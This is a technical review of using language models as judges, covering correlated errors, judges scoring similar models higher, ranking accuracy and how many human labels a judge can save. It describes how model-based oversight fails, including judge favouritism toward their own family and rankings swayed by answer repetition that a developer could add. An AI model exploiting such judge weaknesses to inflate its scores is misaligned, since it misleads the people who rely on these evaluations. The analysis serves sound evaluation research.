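A judge that checks reasoning carefully can still accept a mistake it would have made itself. How often this could happen depends on how often models give the same wrong answers, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the recorded answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard.

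When two models on Helm both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The pair that agreed most often, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

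Kim and colleagues then used a regression to relate the agreement rate to the models' accuracy and origins. The table shows the agreement rates I calculated from that regression for two models from different developers. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average accuracy.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Both models low | 52% | 39% |
| Both average | 60% | 40% |
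| Both high | 74% | 45% |
| Added if they share a developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Added if they share a base architecture | not measured | 8 points |

On Helm, the overlap in models' mistakes depends much more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer, so choosing a judge from another company removes only a small part of it. On HuggingFace, where many entries are adapted from the same few base models, origin matters more.

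A high agreement rate can have causes other than similar training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and accurate models mainly miss questions that have a very tempting one, so they can end up choosing the same wrong option. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer also count as making the same mistake.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, try to remove these effects. For each pair among 18 models, they use the other 16 to estimate how difficult each question is. From that they calculate how likely each of the two models is to fail it. Their index is the average over all T questions of

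(1 − d)ʷ × (F − p₁p₂)

where d is the share of the other models that failed, F is 1 if both models in the pair failed and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are their estimated chances of failing. The exponent w gives more weight to easy questions, on which a joint failure is more surprising. A second index asks whether the two chose the same wrong option more often than that option's popularity among the other models would predict.

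Some pairs of models still failed together significantly more often than expected, so difficulty and tempting options can't account for all the overlap. The method may miss the most dangerous mistakes, because a mistake that nearly all 18 models share just makes the question look difficult.

### How a judge misjudges weaker and stronger models

Kim and colleagues also calculated what scores a judge would give if it used its own answers as the answer key. Such a judge would overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, and underrate more accurate ones.

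Suppose such a judge answers 80% of the questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. It grades one model that is right on 60% of the questions and another that is right on 95%. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on Helm.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right: accepts, correctly | 55% | 78% |
| Same wrong answer: accepts, wrongly | 9% | 1.8% |
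| Only the answering model right: rejects, wrongly | 5% | 17% |
| Only the judge right: rejects, correctly | 25% | 2% |
| Different wrong answers: rejects, correctly | 6% | 1.2% |
| **Score the judge gives** | **64%** | **79.8%** |
| True accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Judging accuracy | 86% | 81.2% |

The score is the sum of the first two rows, so its error is the share of identical wrong answers minus the share of questions that only the answering model got right. This error is +4 points for the weaker model (9 − 5) and −15.2 points for the stronger one (1.8 − 17). The scores therefore show a gap of about 16 points between the models when the true gap is 35, which matters for league tables.

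The judge is about equally accurate on both models' answers, but it mostly errs by accepting wrong answers from the weaker model and by rejecting correct answers from the stronger one. It still accepts a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers, 36% (1.8 out of 5) compared with 22.5% (9 out of 40) for the weaker model, so it is less reliable for catching the occasional mistakes of a very good model.

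### Similar models get higher scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read and graded actual answers. They first needed a measure of how similar two models are that doesn't rise just because both are accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, is

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If the models are right with probability p₁ and p₂ on questions with k options,

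c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

Zero means no more agreement than chance, and values near 1 mean almost identical answers. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice.

Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 four-option questions, which makes c_exp 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. Both are right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12. If they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 12, they agree on 80 questions and κₚ is 0.42. If they give the same wrong answer on only 2, they agree on 74 and κₚ is 0.25. Error consistency, an older measure, is 0.5 in both cases because it ignores which wrong answer a model gives (own arithmetic).

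Nine judges graded up to 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without reference answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain this correlation, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all nine were statistically significant.

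Based on their regressions, if two models are equally accurate, the one whose κₚ is 0.1 higher would score about 5 points higher with Qwen2.5-72B as judge and 11 or 12 points higher with Llama-3.1-8B (own arithmetic). The larger Qwen and Llama judges are generally less affected than the small ones, which is a point in favour of strong judges but not a reason to treat them as neutral.

One weakness of the control for accuracy is that it uses the models' multiple-choice scores, while the judges graded free-text answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although their multiple-choice scores were 41% and 51%. But Goel and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models do unusually well on free-text answers. Some of the apparent favouritism in this example may therefore be deserved, and this mismatch could also raise the partial correlations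 for judges from those families.

To check the judges, Goel and colleagues had five models with access to the correct answers vote on each response. The judges generally ranked the answering models well but accepted too many wrong answers compared with that vote. Llama-3.1-8B was too lenient even with weak models. Qwen2.5-72B was much better at rejecting weak models' mistakes, but became more lenient as the answering models got stronger. This pattern resembles the rise from 22.5% to 36% in the example above.

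### Whether mistakes converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups had more similar models, both on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend.

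Errors in the answer key could explain part of the rise in κₚ with accuracy. On a ten-option benchmark with 4% of its keys wrong, two models whose mistakes are otherwise unrelated would have a κₚ of about 0.08 if both scored 70%, and about 0.36 if both scored 90% (own arithmetic). κₚ is higher at 90% because the wrong keys account for a larger share of the models' apparent mistakes. Goel and colleagues limited this problem by choosing benchmarks that their models had not saturated, but it would grow if the analysis were repeated with today's best models.

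Newer studies measure how often judges err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of ρ carries about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges, which here is 10/2.89, or 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, a difference that looked significant no longer did once they allowed for shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 on a text-labelling task, which reduces nine judges to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

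Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a pool of frontier models missed the same 6 of 200 hard MMLU-Pro questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. Errors in the answer key could noticeably change a count this small. Still, these results make it risky to treat agreement among several top models as proof that an answer is right.

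### A judge need not match answers to its own

Kim and colleagues calculated their judges' verdicts rather than having models judge answers. They assumed that a judge accepts an answer exactly when it matches the judge's own, but a judge that reads the working may find an error it would have made itself, or recognise a correct argument it could not have produced.

Lin and colleagues' judges often departed from this assumption, accepting right answers to questions they had failed and wrong answers to questions they had solved. Suppose the judge in the example also accepts 70% of the right answers to questions it failed. The stronger model's score then rises from 79.8% to 91.7%, close to its true 95%, while the weaker model's rises from 64% to 67.5%, further above its true 60% (own arithmetic). Underrating stronger models therefore depends heavily on the matching assumption, but overrating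 weaker ones does not. Goel and colleagues' judges are closer to this revised example than to Kim and colleagues' calculation, since they erred mainly by accepting too many answers.

Shared mistakes seem to affect judges that give their own verdicts. Goel and colleagues' partial correlations support this, and Kuai and colleagues found that judges were more likely to accept too many answers when they had a stronger tendency to fail together with the answering model. The correlation was about 0.51 on a separate set of MMLU-Pro questions and 0.44 on MATH500, where models don't choose from a list. Giving less weight to judges that resembled the answering model or each other raised a panel's accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote. Lu and colleagues' finding of higher false positive rates within model families is also consistent with an effect of shared mistakes. These results don't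 establish cause, because nobody has made a judge less similar to an answering model without changing the judge's ability.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily remove shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of model, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The study counted disagreements with human raters as errors, and those raters may have followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. The result may therefore not carry over to maths or code, where reasoning made Chen and colleagues' judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers.

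## Rankings of whole models and the limit set by the judge's own accuracy

A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models correctly, provided its errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose a judge compares two models' answers to every question. On discordant pairs it picks the right answer with probability c, and on all other pairs it tosses a coin. If the models' task accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the first model wins this share of the comparisons:

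½ + (a₁ − a₂)(c − ½)

If c is above ½, the better model wins more than half of the comparisons, so even a poor judge can rank two models correctly given enough questions. The table shows roughly how many questions this takes for a 95% probability of the right order (own calculations).

| Right verdicts on discordant pairs | Models 10 points apart | Models 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 330 | 8,400 |
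| 75% | 1,100 | 27,000 |
| 55% | 27,000 | 680,000 |

Dorner and Hardt prove a related result in *Don't Label Twice*. When using noisy labels to find the better of two classifiers, it is best to collect one label each for more samples rather than several labels each for fewer samples.

Real judges' errors depend on which model wrote the answer, so extra questions may not make the ranking more accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ranked the ten best models on Helm's MMLU leaderboard using a judge's answers in place of the answer key. An artificial judge that was right 60% of the time, and otherwise chose a random wrong option, kept the order almost intact. Llama 3 70B produced a very different order, even though it was right 79% of the time.

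### Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

Leaderboards often convert pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Two models of equal strength each win 50% of the time, and a model with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time. A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. The formula also predicts results between models that were never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

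Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether such rankings match the models' accuracy. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so that models had to write out their answers. A judge without a reference then said which of two answers it was more confident was correct. To compare the resulting ranking with the accuracy ranking, they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

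C is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | Phi-4 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
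| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Mean | | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The first three judges are OpenAI reasoning models, and the other two don't reason at length. Remeli and Hardt's ICML 2026 slides put tau above 0.79 across all benchmarks. In the paper, 0.79 is gpt-oss-20b's average tau, and its tau on SimpleQA is well below that.

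The reasoning judges do better on average, but small differences between judges' scores mean little. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between o3's 0.73 and Phi-4's 0.91 comes from six of the 66 model pairs (my calculation).

The models were also fairly easy to tell apart, because they ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Claude Opus 4 and Remeli and Hardt removed models that were within a point of another in accuracy. Restoring the removed models on GSM8K increased the number of models from 27 to 41 but lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. However, tau counts all pairs equally, so a judge can reach 0.8 by separating strong models from weak ones even if it ranks the top few in the wrong order.

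Almost 58% of the comparisons had no right verdict, because both answers were right or both were wrong. A ranking based only on those comparisons still had an average tau of 0.68. One reason is that some models, mostly weaker ones, keep repeating themselves after the final answer. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to answers that didn't have it. o3's rate of choosing the first answer fell from 65% to 29% when they added repetition to that answer, and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. On discordant pairs, where only one answer was right, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. So part of the ranking's accuracy depends on repetition that a developer could remove without making the model better at the task.

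Correcting for answer length, formatting and self-preference changed the rankings little, and such corrections can also do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length on a set of summaries made a judge worse at finding the best ones, with recovery falling from 0.52 to 0.43. Human raters had given the longer summaries higher scores.

### Judges that know almost none of the answers

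SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and four of the five judges could answer fewer than one in ten. Remeli and Hardt also had each judge label single answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and ranked the models by those labels.

| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau, pairwise | Tau, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
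| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

In the pointwise column, the judges rank in the same order as they do at answering the questions. This is limited evidence for choosing the best solver as the judge, because there are only five judges and some of their scores have little to do with knowledge. Gemma accepted 91% of the attempted answers, and the few it rejected happened to come mostly from the weakest models. Phi-4 marked most refusals to answer as incorrect, which lowered the scores of models that decline to answer when they don't know.

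Three of the four weak judges did better with pairwise verdicts. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of model pairs it put in the wrong order fell from 38% to about 20%. A judge can apparently rank models on questions it can't answer, perhaps because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, or because weaker models' answers look worse. Such a judge's ranking is still clearly less accurate than o3's, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know which kind of judge they had.

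### Agreement with GPT-4o

Open-ended requests usually have no answer key. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) studied such requests in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, so their experiment measures preference rather than correctness.

Fifteen models answered 805 requests from AlpacaEval and 500 more technical ones from Arena-Hard. GPT-4o compared each answer with one by an older GPT-4 model, and each model's win rate determined its rank as a writer. The models then judged similar pairs themselves, and their agreement with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa) determined their rank as judges. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.97 on Arena-Hard.

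Those values exclude every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when Liu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. This filter removed 58% of the pairs on AlpacaEval and 51% on Arena-Hard. Without it, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.79. The filter is reasonable, because a contradictory verdict is no use as a standard, but the 0.97 applies only to comparisons where GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders. Weaker models in GPT-4o's place generally gave lower correlations, though Llama 3 70B still reached about 0.9 on Arena-Hard.

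A model can rank highly both as a writer and as a judge because its preferences match GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues turned the judging test into a benchmark for 23 models. With GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, an earlier version of GPT-4o came second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came tenth. When they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and the earlier GPT-4o fell to joint seventh.

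The same 23 models also have scores on MixEval-Hard, which compares their answers with known correct ones, so we can check how well agreement with GPT-4o tracks correctness. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each measure of how well the models answer and how closely they agree with GPT-4o when judging (calculated for this report from the published scores).

| Measure of answering | All 23 models | Best eleven on that measure |
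|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o prefers the answers | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Answers are correct | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Most of the correlation comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Among the best eleven models, neither correlation value is distinguishable from zero, so these scores would be little help in choosing among them.

Strong models aren't necessarily closer to people's preferences either. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had voted on. They compared each judge's ranking of nine models with the users' ranking, and tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.89, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 only 0.67. Han and Kim point out that this doesn't make Haiku's verdicts more correct. Judges agreed better in *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), where three large models' rankings had Spearman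 correlations of at least 0.85 with each other.

### How a better model can get a lower score

For each model, Dorner and colleagues calculate the judge's bias, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. The ranking stays correct if this bias is the same for every model, but it can go wrong if the bias changes as models become more accurate than the judge.

In a hypothetical example, a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 others, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 others.

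| | True accuracy | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 95% |
| Model B | 95% | 85% |

Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the judge accepts all of A's mistakes and penalises B for every improvement. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely on yes/no questions whenever the ranked models all solve everything the judge solves. Real models don't fit this condition as neatly, and the inflation of weaker models' scores described earlier is a milder form of the same effect.

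High judging accuracy does little to guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that is right about 90% of each model's answers could overstate or understate each model's score by up to 10 points, so its ranking is only guaranteed to be correct for models more than 20 points apart. Guaranteeing the ranking of models 2 points apart would require a judging accuracy above 99%.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few true labels

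If people check a random sample of a model's answers, they can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues analyse a method called prediction-powered inference. With n answers that have true labels and a much larger number N that have only the judge's verdict, the estimate of the model's accuracy is

(share right among the n) + λ × [(share accepted among the N) − (share accepted among the n)]

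Suppose people label 1,000 answers and find 90% correct. The judge accepts 80% of those answers and 81% of another 100,000 unlabelled ones. The judge's bias on the labelled answers is −10 points, so the simple correction, with λ = 1, gives an estimated accuracy of 81 + 10 = 91%.

The simple version may be no more precise than the 1,000 labels alone, and the best λ depends on how the verdicts vary with the truth. If this judge errs only by rejecting right answers, the best λ is about ½, the estimate is 90.5%, and the 95% margin of error shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.4 (own arithmetic).

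In general, with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the method needs only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels for the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth across the answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that the method reaches the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, so no other unbiased method does better.

The proof assumes that verdicts and labels are yes/no, that people label a random sample, and that the method ignores what the questions are about. It also treats the judge's bias as unknown for each new model. Another kind of correction estimates how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, then uses those rates to estimate the true score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference are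 more precise than this correction.

### Why the saving stops at half

By the main theorem, if a judge's judging accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the task accuracy of the model it judges, then ρ² is at most ½, so using the judge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

To prove it, Dorner and colleagues hold both accuracies fixed and vary how the judge's errors divide between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. At realistic accuracies, ρ² is highest when the judge catches every wrong answer and all its errors are false alarms. If the judge and the model are equally accurate, with accuracy x, this best case gives

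ρ² = (2x − 1)/(2x)

which rises towards ½ as x approaches 1. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many errors raises a false alarm for every mistake it catches. People still have to label answers to find out how many of the rejections are deserved.

The table applies this to a model that gets 900 of every 1,000 answers right, assuming that a given precision would take 1,000 labels without a judge (own arithmetic).

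| Judge's behaviour per 1,000 answers | Judging accuracy | ρ² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accepts 50 wrong answers, rejects 50 right ones | 90% | 0.20 | 802 |
| Rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones | 90% | 0.44 | 556 |
| Rejects all 100 wrong answers and 50 right ones | 95% | 0.63 | 370 |

The first three judges are equally accurate, but the share of labels they save ranges from nothing to almost half. The limit does not apply to the fourth because it makes only half as many errors as the model. Dorner and colleagues show that the judge saves at most a ninth of the labels, or 111 out of 1,000, if both it and the model answer yes/no questions and the model solves everything the judge solves, as in the reversed ranking.

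They also measured ρ for real judges and calculated the largest share of labels each judge could save. On MMLU, where a verdict was whether an answer matched the judge's own, that share was mostly well under half for GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It passed half only when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-bench, with experts' preferences as the truth, GPT-4's share came close to half for some models but never reached it.

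Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects changed little. When Claude judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded half in only six of them. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of a yes/no verdict, consistently increased the saving. It stayed below half when the model being judged was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge, but slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B, which is 5% less accurate.

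### Grading a new model with the best existing one

A newly released model may be better than every model available to judge it, and the limit applies in that case. Suppose two new models are right on 90% and 91% of questions. If they answer separate samples of questions, showing that they differ takes about 6,600 true labels per model. A judge no more accurate than the models could cut that to about 3,300 at best (own arithmetic). Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce the number of labels further, with or without a judge.

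Comparing two models without labels assumes that the judge's bias is nearly the same for both. Remeli and Hardt's results suggest that this assumption often holds well enough to separate models that are far apart. Confirming a one-point lead at the top of a leaderboard requires much stronger evidence.

The limit depends on how accurately the judge grades answers. On yes/no questions, this equals the judge's own accuracy at the task, but it can be higher on other tasks, for instance when answers are easy to check or the judge has an expert's reference answer. Without such help, the requirement gets harder to meet as models improve. If a new model is right 95% of the time, a judge has to grade more than 95% of its answers correctly to save more than half of the labels, which means it has to do better than a judge that accepts every answer.

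The best existing model is more useful for grading much weaker models, such as the small, cheap ones that many applications use. Its judging accuracy can then be far above their task accuracy, and a few hundred true labels combined with its grades may be as informative as a thousand true labels alone.
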